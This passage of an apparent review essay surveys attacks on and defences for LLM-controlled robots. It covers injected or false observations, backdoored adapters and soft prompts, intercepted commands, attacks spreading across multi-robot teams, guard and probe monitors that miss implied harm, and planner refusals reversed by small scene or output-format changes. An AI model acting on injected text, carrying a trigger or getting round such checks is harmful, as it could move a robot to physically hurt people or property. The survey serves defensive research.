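The range-sensor attack works only if the attacker can send messages through the robot's middleware. Dorzhiev concedes that, in the unprotected configuration the study assumes, the same attacker could take control of the robot by sending velocity commands directly. The 100% success rate therefore does not show that the attack gives the attacker any new power.

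Dorzhiev gives three reasons the result still matters. A monitor might accept only wheel commands that match the planner's decisions, which would block a forged command but not this attack. The logs would also look consistent, because they would show an obstacle and a robot that stopped for it. Finally, the experiment tests whether the planner compares sensor readings with other evidence before relying on them.

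The first two reasons are persuasive because they concern detection rather than power. An investigator who found a stray velocity command would know that something was wrong, but a robot that halts in front of a reported obstacle looks normal. The third reason is weaker because the planner received a text summary of one sensor and apparently had little to compare it with. Dorzhiev accepts that a 100% rate was to be expected.

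ROS 2 has optional security features that can authenticate the programs that send messages, which would stop an unauthorised program from publishing scanner readings or wheel commands. These features are off by default. Dorzhiev did not test an attacker who cannot send wheel commands directly and instead deceives the scanner from outside, for instance with another laser. The whole study ran in simulation or on prepared files.

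### A changed plan is not yet a changed action

False information can be more effective than false instructions. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the text a planner receives about where objects are, what they can do and how the last action went, but left the user's request unchanged. They recorded separately whether the plan and the final scene met the attacker's goal in three simulated environments.

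| Planner | Plans that met the attacker's goal | Final scenes that did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

About half of the attacks on DeepSeek and Qwen succeeded at the planning stage but failed in the simulator. GPT-5.6-luna resisted attacks more often at the planning stage, but attacks on it succeeded in the simulator about as often as attacks on the other models.

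The gap between plan and result is not a reliable defence. The rates include only tasks that the robot completed without interference, which with DeepSeek was 25% to 69% of tasks, depending on the environment. The robots probably fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons that they fail at the user's, so the gap could narrow as robots improve.

Liu and colleagues also put an ordinary hostile command in the same place, with DeepSeek as planner. The command changed 80.5% of plans and 34.6% of final scenes, both lower than the figures for false facts. A planner that perfectly separated instructions from observations would ignore the command, but it could still base its plan on a false statement about which room the mug is in.

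In the kitchen experiments of Nagaraja and colleagues, the share of the attacker's actions that the robot attempted was only two percentage points higher than the share it completed, averaged over the five kinds of wording. But the attacker's main goal was simple, requiring the robot only to break two objects. When the goal was a chain of four dependent steps, attacks that placed hostile text among the observations achieved an average of 15% of the steps, compared with 63% of the simpler goal. The researchers' explanation is that only the module choosing the next action acted on the observations, while the module that set subtasks kept returning the robot to its proper job.

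In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot finished both its own task and the attacker's. A monitor that checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have reported success in those runs.

Liu and colleagues also gave one demonstration on a real humanoid, which was told to follow a route and return to the start. When the planner's text contained false information, the robot left the route and walked towards a computer. The robot did not send camera images to its planner, so the researchers typed the scene description themselves. The demonstration therefore covers the path from text to physical motion, while the photographs in *CHAI* cover the path from a printed sign to the planner's answer. No experiment has yet covered both paths on one physical robot.

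### Should a robot ignore the text it sees?

The simplest remedy is to hide text from the planner. When Samarakoon and colleagues covered all the writing in their photographs before the model received them, no attack succeeded. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced the attacks' success rate to 0.3% for Gemini but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. Neither measure harmed ordinary performance, but the task was sorting plastic fruit, which requires no reading, whereas a robot that fetches medicine has to read the label on the bottle.

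Burbano and colleagues make a similar point about public places. A household robot could accept instructions only from a fixed list of people, but a driverless car may have to obey a sign held up by a road worker it has never encountered. They argue that the robot needs to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission, but they did not build or test a way to do this.

For some jobs, a narrower rule may be enough. For example, a robot could be allowed to use the label on a medicine bottle to decide which bottle to pick up, but not which patient receives it. A label then couldn't redirect the delivery, although a false one could still lead the robot to pick up the wrong medicine.

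## What happens when an upstream module is compromised?

The planners that obeyed signs and labels worked as designed, and the attacker changed only what they read. An attacker may instead alter the planner, replace it, or change its commands on their way to the robot. In each case the action policy still receives an ordinary sentence or function call.

### Fooled, altered, replaced or intercepted

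Suppose the user asks for the blue mug, but the robot receives a command to pick up the red one. The table lists four possible causes.

| Cause | Example | Would a format check stop it? | Would a sender check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner fooled | A hostile note beside the mug changed its choice | No | No |
| Planner altered | Somebody trained a backdoor into it | No | No |
| Planner replaced | Somebody installed another model or new standing instructions | No | Only if the replacement lacks the planner's credentials |
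| Command intercepted | Somebody on the network changed "blue" to "red" | No | Yes, if the planner signs its commands |

If a compromised planner sends "pick up the red mug" when the user asked for the blue one, the command still passes a format check, because the robot knows both objects. It also passes a sender check, such as a digital signature, which confirms that the message came from the planner and that nobody changed it on the way. Both checks are worth having, but neither can detect the substitution, because neither takes the user's request ℓ as an input. A check that can detect it also needs ℓ, from a source that the planner cannot alter.

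*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes attacks that intercept the connection between a robot and its cloud model. The attacker can alter the data the robot sends, which fools an intact model, or the commands the model sends back. In the paper's example, the model orders a cleaning robot to stop, and the attacker changes the order to "continue". Better safety training would not help, because the model made the right decision.

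The threat model by Nagaraja and colleagues includes an attacker who alters the robot's acknowledgements and error messages, so the planner's record no longer matches the robot's physical state. The planner may then reason correctly and still send the wrong command. Authentication would help on both connections, but Dorzhiev notes that most ROS 2 robots run without it.

*Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) reports that researchers replaced the standing instructions of a consumer social robot's language model through a management interface that required no password. They needed access to the robot's network. The change took less than two seconds and, in one configuration, survived a restart. The robot then spoke differently, but the experiment did not confirm a change in its movement. A conversation filter would not have caught the attack, because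 nobody had said anything hostile to the robot.

### A backdoor in the words and a backdoor in the command

Developers often adapt a general language model to a particular robot with an adapter, a small file of extra parameters loaded alongside the original model. People share adapters through public repositories, so an attacker could publish a tampered one for others to install. Gong and colleagues classify such compromises by where they begin, so a tampered model file counts as a fault in the model and a tampered ROS 2 security package as a fault in the software supply chain, even if both cause the same unsafe movement.

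In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (April 2026), Mingyang Xie and Jin Wei-Kocsis put backdoors into adapters for four open models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The models drove a simulated robot and a small physical car through ROS 2. The attacker controls only the fine-tuning and does not tamper with the user's requests, the middleware or the network.

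One version of the backdoor affected the instruction that the model first wrote in words, such as "move forward". The trigger changed those words. But when the software then prompted the model for a JSON command, the model reverted to the user's request, so the backdoor did not reliably change how the robot's wheels moved.

The second version affected the JSON command itself. When the trigger was present, the robot turned left in an average of 83% of trials instead of doing what the user had asked. Without the trigger, it acted correctly in more than 93% of trials, and the response still took less than a second.

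Xie and Wei-Kocsis conclude that a backdoor must match the format that the control software executes. Corrupted sentences could still do harm in other robots. In Hi Robot, the action policy executes the sentence itself, and no later step returns to the user's request. In the car's system, the words were more like a draft of the final command. The first backdoor probably failed because the model still had the request when it wrote that command, but the researchers did not test this by removing the request. They also give no success rate for that version, so "not reliably" could mean anything from never to fairly often.

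The accuracy figure should not fully reassure the attacker, because the system responded correctly almost every time before the tampering and the backdoor may have lowered ordinary performance by a few points. A developer with a clean adapter could look for such a drop, but someone who had downloaded only the tampered adapter would have nothing to compare it with.

### A second model compares the command with the request

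Xie and Wei-Kocsis then placed another language model, Llama-3-8B, between the planner and the control software. This model compared the user's request with the proposed JSON command and blocked the command if the two disagreed. Attack success fell from 83% to about 20%, while normal accuracy stayed about the same.

The tradeoff was a longer delay between request and movement, which rose from under one second to between 8 and 9 seconds. These figures exclude the DeepSeek model, whose speed varied too much after fine-tuning. Models with about three billion parameters would presumably have been faster, but their judgements were inconsistent in early trials.

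A robot that moves at 0.5 metres a second and follows its last command until a new one arrives would travel about 4 metres during an 8-second check, and an order to turn away from somebody would come too late. The car's commands included a duration, so it would presumably finish one and wait for the next. The delay is another reason to let a stop command bypass the planner and its checks.

The car was also an easy case because it had only four movements. A verifier can easily detect that "turn left" contradicts "move forward". Deciding whether "open the cupboard" is part of "make me some tea" is harder, and a verifier that required a close match would block many necessary steps.

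### A clean model with a tampered add-on

An attacker can compromise the system without modifying the main model. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) studied robots that send their requests to a general language model on a central server. With each request, the robot sends a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors that adapts the model to a job such as kitchen work. The attacker supplies training data for the soft prompt or has access to its training, but cannot change the server's model or the robot's hardware.

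Researchers at Binghamton University tested seven open models, with up to eight billion parameters, on household tasks. When a request contained a trigger, the attack succeeded 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, what they call clean data accuracy was between 99.4% and 100%.

Both figures describe written plans. The first is the share of the attacker's steps that appeared in the plan, so a plan with two of three steps gets partial credit. The second measures only whether harmful steps stayed out of the plan, so a useless but harmless one would count as accurate.

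They therefore ran plans from five of the models, without any trigger, for six household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. On average, each model did slightly better with the tampered soft prompt than with a clean one. Llama-2-7B's success rate, for example, rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. Llama-2-7B's fell from 96.9% to 61.5% for working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television. Because the changes went both ways, they look more like differences between training runs than a sign of the backdoor, and an operator could hardly use them to detect it.

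Al Nahian and colleagues also had a physical arm on a mobile base carry out one harmful plan with toy objects in a staged scene. The demonstration shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but it gives no success rate for hardware. The study did not cover proprietary models or tasks outside the home.

In this design, the backdoor is in the soft prompt, not the server's model, so inspecting the model would not reveal it. The developer would need to know who trained the soft prompt and on what data. Scanning the soft prompt may be difficult, because the backdoor responds to several triggers and some detection methods look for one dominant link between a word and an output. The researchers discuss possible defences but did not test any in that paper.

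### Judging a plan one step at a time

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same group, presents a defence that uses a second language model to judge the planner's output. Harmful steps can be hard to spot in a long plan because each may look harmless. In one example, a robot disposes of a box, and only someone who remembers an earlier step would know that it contains medicine.

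PROTEA deals with this in three stages:

1. It removes objects that the plan does not involve from the description of the room.
2. The judge examines the next action, given the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far.
3. If the judge accepts the action, another model call predicts how it changes those objects, and the program stores the result for the next step.

A ten-step plan therefore needs about twenty model calls. The paper does not report how long they take.

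To test PROTEA, the researchers inserted harmful behaviours from a list of 91 into 750 harmless household plans. The harmful steps were together at the beginning or end of the plan in the easy cases, and separated by at least five ordinary steps in the hard ones. Six models judged the plans, first by reading each one as a whole and then by using PROTEA.

The table shows three of them. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans the judge flagged.

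| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these judges, the extra work produced more false alarms and caught hardly any more harmful plans. They objected to throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous, and to switching on one light after switching off another. If half of the test plans were harmful, Grok's figures imply that it flagged about 43% of the harmless plans with PROTEA and 7% when it read them whole. In a real home, where nearly all plans are harmless, most of its alarms would be false.

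The other three judges had more room to improve. When they read whole plans, Llama 3.3-70B caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Removing irrelevant objects raised their recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, and the full method raised it further. The full method also helped with the loss of important items such as keys and phones, which was the hardest category for every judge. Throwing something away is a normal household action, so the judge has to track what the robot is holding.

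Altaweel and colleagues created their harmful plans by inserting steps, and did not test PROTEA on plans from a planner with the MuTRAP backdoor. Their physical demonstration shows a robot carrying out a harmful plan, but does not show PROTEA stopping one. They also assume that nobody has compromised the judge. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) makes the harsher assumption that the attacker fully controls the planner, and relies on authenticated inputs and a separate gate.

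PROTEA and the verifier on the car would catch different errors. PROTEA looks for harm, and its listed inputs do not include the user's request, so it would probably accept a plan to fetch the wrong mug. The car's verifier looks for a mismatch with the request. It can block a harmless left turn that nobody wanted, but a user who asks for something dangerous gets a command that matches. (Rules written in advance are a third approach, with strengths and gaps of their own.)

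### One robot's input, another robot's action

A single planner may direct several robots. In Nagaraja and colleagues' simulated kitchen, one call to GPT-4o-mini takes in every robot's observations and returns an action for each. The researchers put hostile text into one robot's observations and recorded whether a second robot, with clean observations, carried out any of the attacker's actions.

With two robots, hostile text in the first robot's observations affected the second in all five runs, but hostile text in the second's observations never affected the first. With three robots, hostile text given to the first affected each of the others in three of five runs, while hostile text given to the third affected neither of the others.

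Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt. They argue that when the hostile text belongs to the second robot, the model has already written the first robot's action before it reads the text. This explanation is doubtful, because in a single call a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. The results would also fit a tendency to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. When both robots received hostile text, the second averaged 7.2 hostile actions and the first 2.4. Changing the order of the answers while keeping the order of the observations would help distinguish the two explanations.

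A compromised upstream module can also make accountability harder to establish. When only the first robot received hostile text, it averaged 0.6 hostile actions and 23.6 useful ones per run, while the second averaged 2.0 hostile actions. A reviewer comparing their behaviour would suspect the second robot, although the attack came in through the first. Tracing the attack would require a provenance record linking each command to the input behind it.

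Making a separate model call for each robot stopped the spread. In a direct comparison, the second robot acted for the attacker in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls. The sample is small, but the attack also didn't spread in five more runs with three robots and separate calls. The first robot still followed the text in its own observations, so the team completed 50% of the attacker's actions, down from 90%.

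In three of the five two-robot runs with separate calls, the shared planner put hostile subtasks on the second robot's list. The robot ignored them each time and kept to the original task, which was also in its prompt. The first backdoor on the car failed similarly. In both systems, the model that chose the final command could still use the original request.

Attacks could still spread through the robots' shared memory. In a further test with different hostile text, false information entered that memory in all five runs, and in one run the second robot acted on it after finishing its own task. Ending a robot's session as soon as its task is complete would prevent this. Separate memories would give more protection, but the robots would lose some of the knowledge they need to cooperate. The researchers tested neither measure.

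### When robots pass messages to each other

Giving every robot its own language model removes the shared prompt, but the robots still have to coordinate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of robots that message one another in ordinary language in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*. The attacker could talk to only one robot. The three scenarios were a warehouse patrol, a hospital where robots must respect privacy, and an escort for dangerous cargo.

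The researchers recorded 832 unsafe events. The robot that the attacker spoke to triggered 320 of them directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 512, or 61.5%. In 44.2% of the events, the hostile content had travelled at least three hops, and in 10.3% at least five. (The paper's text describes the 44.2% as a share of runs, but its table counts events.) A guard that monitors only the conversation with the outsider would miss the forwarded messages that triggered most of these events.

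Resisting direct requests to break its rules did not stop a model from spreading the attack. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, scored 100 out of 100 for this resistance. In the warehouse scenario, it still scored 0.62 for infectiousness, which measures spread to other robots, compared with 0.69 for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The attack also needed fewer rounds with GPT-5.1, an average of 4.4 compared with 11.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

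The scores from Huang and colleagues are easy to misread. Infectiousness runs from 0 to 1, but it weights the stages of an attack and gives more credit for spread through intermediate robots, so a score of 0.62 does not mean that 62% of the robots misbehaved. Obedience, which reached 1.00 in one case, is the share of accepted instructions that the first robot carried out, so refused instructions don't count. Stealthiness is the proportion of messages that came from the robots rather than the attacker, so a team that exchanges many messages scores well even if a supervisor would notice the attack at once.

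The only protection in these experiments was a set of rules in each robot's prompt. Nobody has shown how much less the attack would spread if robots checked each other's messages instead of treating them as orders. A signature would identify the robot that sent a message, but the sender in this attack is a genuine member of the team.

### Limiting the damage from a false report

In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Bin Khalid and Min (2026) study what happens after an attack has succeeded. Their simulated warehouse has 3 to 12 robots and a central planner that has accepted a false report of obstacles. If every robot replans, even those with clear routes may have to change course, because each robot must avoid the paths that others have reserved.

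One system sends selected robots to check the places that matter. Other robots take a provisional detour if a reported obstacle is in their way, and the rest carry on. A separate module, which never receives the original false message, assigns these roles. As soon as a robot sees that a reported obstacle is not there, the software reopens the route.

They measure the benefit by the extra distance the fleet travels:

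containment = 1 − (extra distance with the method) / (extra distance if every robot believes the report)

If believing the false report adds 100 squares of travel and the method adds 20, containment is 0.8. A negative value means that the method adds more travel than believing the report would. The system scored between 0.60 and 1.00 in 11 of 12 combinations of team size and report type. In the other, a team of three robots whose routes all crossed the reported obstacles, it scored −0.65 because sending one robot to look added more travel than the detours would have.

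Bin Khalid and Min also tried three simpler ways of checking, which did worse. They sent out the whole team, sent only as many robots as necessary while the others waited, or assigned roles by a fixed rule. All three methods scored below zero in all 12 combinations, so the fleet would have travelled less by accepting the report without checking it. An attacker who wants only to waste a fleet's time could exploit a poorly designed verification procedure as easily as a planner that accepts reports unchecked.

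In the tests, every reported obstacle was false and the robots' sensors were always right, so the results do not show what happens when a report is partly true or when the attacker also controls a robot that goes to check it. The method also works only for claims that a robot can check by looking, such as whether an aisle is clear, and not for claims such as which patient should receive the medicine.

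## Does either layer refuse a harmful command?

Planners sometimes refuse harmful requests, but a small change to the scene or to the form of the answer can reverse the refusal. Most action policies have no way to refuse in words. The policies researchers have tested carry out harmful commands about as readily as harmless ones, unless they were trained not to.

### Refusal, inability and failure

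An action policy outputs numbers for the arm and gripper, so it can't state a refusal the way a chat model can by writing "I can't help with that". The closest it can come to refusing is to hold the arm still.

Training does little to teach the action policy to refuse a harmful command. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that each recorded demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some developers delete the steps in which the robot does not move. The training data then contain no example in which the right response is to stay still.

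A robot may leave a harmful task undone because of refusal, inability or failure. It refuses when it could do the task but holds back because of the harm. It is unable when it lacks the skill or cannot process the instruction. It fails when it tries and something goes wrong, such as a knife slipping from the gripper. A test that counts only finished tasks scores all three as zero, but inability and failure protect people only until the robot becomes more capable.

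### The same task with a harmful reason

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether the reason given for a task changes what a policy does. They took five kitchen tasks from LIBERO's Goal group, such as turning on the stove or putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a reason to each instruction. Each reason had four versions of similar length. One was a harmless control, and the other three stated a harmful purpose, each more explicitly than the last.

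In one example, a speaker asks the robot to turn on a stove where a cat likes to lie. The wording of that request is the same at every level. At the first level, the speaker only implies harm, by saying that the cat should learn the stove is not its place. At the second, the speaker says that the heat will burn the cat's paws. At the third, the speaker says that burning them is the aim.

A language model wrote 75 sets of reasons. Two models, including the one that wrote them, checked whether each set kept the same intent and fitted the scene, and 51 sets passed. For the robot runs, the researchers used seven sets per task and five starting layouts, which gave 175 runs of π0.5 for each version.

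π0.5 completed 97.1% of the runs with harmless reasons. With harmful ones it completed 95.4%, 96.6% and 95.4%, from the least to the most explicit. Even an openly stated wish to do harm made no appreciable difference.

OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the harmful tasks, but this shows inability rather than refusal, because it also failed whenever the reason was harmless. Over four tasks, it completed 19 of 20 runs with the plain instruction and none of 560 with a reason attached. It still worked with 20 meaningless filler words or short additions such as "for dinner tonight", but a harmless reason of 12 to 14 words was enough to make it fail. LIBERO pairs each task with a single fixed sentence, so the policy's training included no reasons. A version trained on more varied language might well lose this accidental protection.

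### What the guards caught

Neither policy responded to the harm, so any protection had to come from outside the policies. Karne and Balaji tried three guards, separate classifiers that label an instruction as harmful or harmless. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages. The table shows the share of instructions flagged, and the share of implied-harm runs in which π0.5 finished the task and the guard raised no flag.

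| Checker | Harmless reason | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harm announced | Implied-harm runs completed unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% | 87% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% | 95% |
| Human annotators | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% | – |

A fourth guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons through a written policy before it gives a verdict, but it did no better on implied harm, flagging at most 2% of those instructions. The pattern also appears in chat models. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that every monitor tested did worse on harmful requests the model would answer than on those it would refuse.

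The human figures come from two annotators who labelled 200 instructions without knowing the level of each. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Karne and Balaji argue that ambiguity alone cannot explain the guards' misses, because people recognised most of the implied harm.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards, because the annotators also saw harm in 10% of the harmless controls, while the guards flagged none. The researchers also reset the guards' thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions from ASIMOV, a robot-safety benchmark, which allows a fairer comparison. With a threshold that flagged seven of the 71, WildGuard did roughly as well as the annotators. It flagged five of the 51 controls, about the same rate as they did, and missed only 13% of implied-harm runs. Llama Guard 3 still missed 62%, and Qwen3Guard missed 33% while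 flagging 13 of the 51 controls. With thresholds that flagged only one or two of the 71 instructions, the guards missed between 50% and 90% of implied-harm runs.

So some of the guards can detect much of the implied harm, but only at a threshold that also stops many ordinary requests.

### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a robot receives 1,000 instructions, 10 of them harmful, and its guard flags half of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The guard catches 5 harmful instructions and raises 99 false alarms (10% of 990), so about 5% of its 104 alarms are correct.

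More generally, write p for the share of instructions that are harmful, r for the share of those that the guard flags, and f for the share of harmless instructions that it flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If 1% of commands are harmful and a guard catches half of them, half of its alarms would be right only if it flagged about 0.5% of harmless commands. Karne and Balaji's sample is too small to show whether any guard reaches that rate, because one false alarm among its 71 harmless instructions is already 1.4%. When set to a 1.4% false-alarm rate, the three guards flagged between 4% and 33% of the implied-harm instructions. Among 1,000 commands, that would mean about 14 false alarms and at most about three harmful commands caught.

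The figure of 10 in 1,000 is an assumption, and presumably too high for most homes. If the robot refuses every command that raises an alarm, false alarms leave 99 useful jobs undone. If it asks a person to confirm instead, that person answers 104 questions, nearly all about harmless requests.

### Looking for harm inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that works on the numbers inside a neural network instead of on the text. If a policy represents harm internally but does not act on it, a probe might still detect the harm. Karne and Balaji trained probes to separate openly harmful instructions from harmless controls, each time holding out one task for testing.

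They compared models at three stages of development: a language model, the vision-language model built from it, and the action policy built from that. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes were almost perfect at the first two stages but worse in the action policies, especially for implied harm, where the score fell by 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 in π0.5. The score for announced harm fell by 0.14 and 0.03, respectively.

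When used as a monitor, the π0.5 probe flagged only 12% of instructions that implied harm and 16% of those that stated it explicitly. It missed about three quarters of the harmful runs. The researchers consider these rates rough because each threshold was based on fewer than 50 harmless instructions.

The study does not establish that robot training erases a model's knowledge of harm. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.97 or more, so the near-perfect early results may partly reflect vocabulary. Vocabulary can't explain the later drop, since every model received the same text, but the information may have moved to other layers or into a form that a simple probe can't detect. Both policies also had extra training on LIBERO, and the study can't separate its effect from that of robot training in general. The study covers only one simulated kitchen, five tasks and 51 sets of reasons.

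### When the objects make the task dangerous

In those experiments, the movement and the scene were ordinary and only the reason was harmful. In *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the danger comes from the objects instead. Its simulated tasks come in pairs that need nearly the same movement, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a stove. If a policy can do the safe task but doesn't do the dangerous one, lack of skill is a less likely explanation.

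They also recorded how far each run got. A run counts as an attempt once the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, as a commit once the robot reaches the position just before the irreversible step, and as a success once it completes the task. A policy that refuses by holding still never makes an attempt. If it commits and then drops the object, it has failed rather than refused.

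The researchers trained four policies on safe tasks only. As the policies improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous versions. On average, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, but it reached the commit stage in 61% of the dangerous runs. Counting only completed tasks would have classified nearly half of the runs that reached that stage as harmless.

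Training on refusals sharply reduced dangerous completions. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm approaches the objects and then returns to its starting position. In simulation, π0's dangerous completions fell to 4% and its commits to 6%, with no loss on safe tasks. On a real Franka Panda arm, with 100 trials per instruction, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% before and 47.4% after). In one of the real tasks, the robot was told to hand a dangerous object to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin. It did so in 82% of trials before the extra training and in none afterwards.

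An action policy can therefore learn something that works like refusal, but it is less clear how far this generalises. The refusal demonstrations appear to cover the same kinds of scene as the tests, so the results provide little evidence about new hazards. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in pairs that looked and sounded almost alike. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy learned surface patterns rather than what makes an action dangerous.

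They also tried an outside judge, a vision-language model that examined the instruction and the camera image and froze the arm if it detected danger. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away valuables. Averaged over the seven categories, it caught 77% of hazards and stopped 10% of safe tasks. When they compared the judge with and without the image, removing the image raised the share of hazards caught from 83% to 92%, but also raised the share of safe tasks stopped from 14% to 25%.

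### Can a policy hold still?

If a policy can decline a command only by staying still, it has to be able to stay still. Jang and colleagues gave six trained policies an empty instruction in LIBERO's Goal kitchen, with 200 runs each. No policy stayed still in any run. Five of them completed a task that nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, and π0.5 had the highest rate.

Two versions of GR00T also acted when given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", completing some other task in 61% and 73% of runs. The wording determined which task the robot did, but the robot started one regardless.

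The researchers tested three remedies:

- They put a sentence in front of the instruction telling the robot not to move without a task. It never kept any of the policies still, and with three of them it led to more unrequested tasks.
- They compared the policy's first planned movements with those for an empty instruction, and froze the arm if the two were nearly the same. This worked for five policies but cost π0.5 22.5 points of ordinary success.
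- They trained a GR00T policy to hold still when the input contained no task. In 1,800 runs it completed nothing, but the arm often drifted. When an instruction named an object that was not there, the policy still completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs.

These tests involved no hazardous tasks or physical robot, but they show that blocking empty commands is not enough. A garbled transcript or an impossible request still sets the robot moving.

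A robot may also need to stop partway through a task, for instance when the planner recognises a danger late. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task and then handed control to a version trained not to do it. Some of these versions left the stove off when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in nearly every run when they took over partway. Others left a task unfinished by dropping the bottle, which a test that checks only whether the task was completed would count as safe.

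Their own method trains the policy to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is at every stage of the forbidden task. After a mid-task handover, completion of forbidden tasks averaged 1.3%, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and the researchers recorded no drops or falls. In the two task groups with detailed results, the policy still succeeded at 96.9% and 93.1% of its permitted tasks. But each retrained model learned to stop only one forbidden task, the method suits only tasks in which holding still is safe, and somebody else has to decide which tasks to forbid.

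### Planner refusals that change with the scene

A planner outputs text, so it can refuse a harmful command in words. With its July 2026 models, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls involving a VLA.

*Refusals That Bend* (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planner keeps refusing unsafe tasks when the scene changes slightly. The researchers gave Google's ER 2 planner a list of safety rules and 1,121 tasks that a dataset's creators had labelled unsafe, each with a photorealistic image. The planner refused 846. For each of those, the researchers used image-editing software to add an everyday object to the picture and asked again. They did this with 20 different objects per task, one at a time.

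At least one object reversed the refusal in 171 tasks (20.2%). In one, the planner first refused to put travel bags beside a fire exit and named the risk. When the picture included an unrelated object, the planner returned a plan for carrying every bag there.

The 20.2% figure counts a task as reversed if any of 20 attempts succeeded, so some reversals could be due to chance. On average, adding an object reversed the refusal 5.68% of the time, compared with 0.24% for asking again with the original image. At 0.24%, 20 repeats would reverse at most about 5% of the tasks, so chance alone does not explain the result.

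Objects from a fixed list reversed refusals nearly as often as objects that a model had picked for the task (19.0% and 20.7%), in a sample weighted towards easily reversed tasks. Ordinary rearrangement of a room could therefore have the same effect as an attack. The refusals that held mostly concerned hazards named in the instruction or already visible in the picture. Those that changed involved ordinary objects and a plausible request that was dangerous only when carried out in that place. The text guards were also weak against implied harm.

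Lin and colleagues tested one planner on edited images and used another model to judge whether each plan complied. No robot carried out the plans. The finding still matters for planners that run repeatedly, such as Hi Robot's, which runs every second. Such a planner has to refuse again with each new image, and a single lapse may be enough to send the command.

### The form of the answer matters too

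Some planners give the layer below a point or box in the image instead of a sentence. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, put the same harmful questions to five models in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a location. On questions based on robot-safety rules, the models refused 43.8% of the time in words but only 12.7% when asked for a location. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious of the five, went from 86.0% to 39.6%. (The BadRobot experiments showed a similar split.)

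This is probably because developers teach refusal with text examples and pointing with coordinates. Training on refusals in the pointing format raised one model's refusal rate on the robot-safety questions from 4.9% to as much as 89.6%. In one version, the model writes its refusal into a label and returns a tiny placeholder box, so that the downstream software still receives valid output. That software must recognise the placeholder as a refusal, or the robot could reach for the spot shown in the corner of the image.

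Planners also accept many harmless requests that they cannot fulfil, such as fetching an object that is not in the room. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* that the best model they tested declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of such cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a predecessor of ER 2, did so in 16.5%. Better prompting raised the Gemini model's rate to 93.6%, whereas the sentence that Jang and colleagues added for action policies never stopped one from moving. But declining or asking for clarification was the correct response to every request in this benchmark, so a planner that declined everything would score 100%.

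### Should the policy judge purpose at all?

Karne and Balaji suggest that robot training should preserve more of the base model's sensitivity to harm. In a layered robot, though, the policy may never receive the text that shows a command is harmful. A planner would probably reduce the story about the cat to "turn on the stove", so a guard would have to read the user's original request to detect the harm.

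The policy's input also lacks other relevant facts. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that whether an action is harmful depends on the relation between the authority a system uses and the authority it was granted. A hospital robot's trip to the medicine cupboard may be proper when a nurse requests it and improper when a visitor does, even though the movement and the scene are the same. Training cannot teach a policy to tell the two apart if its input does not identify who is asking.

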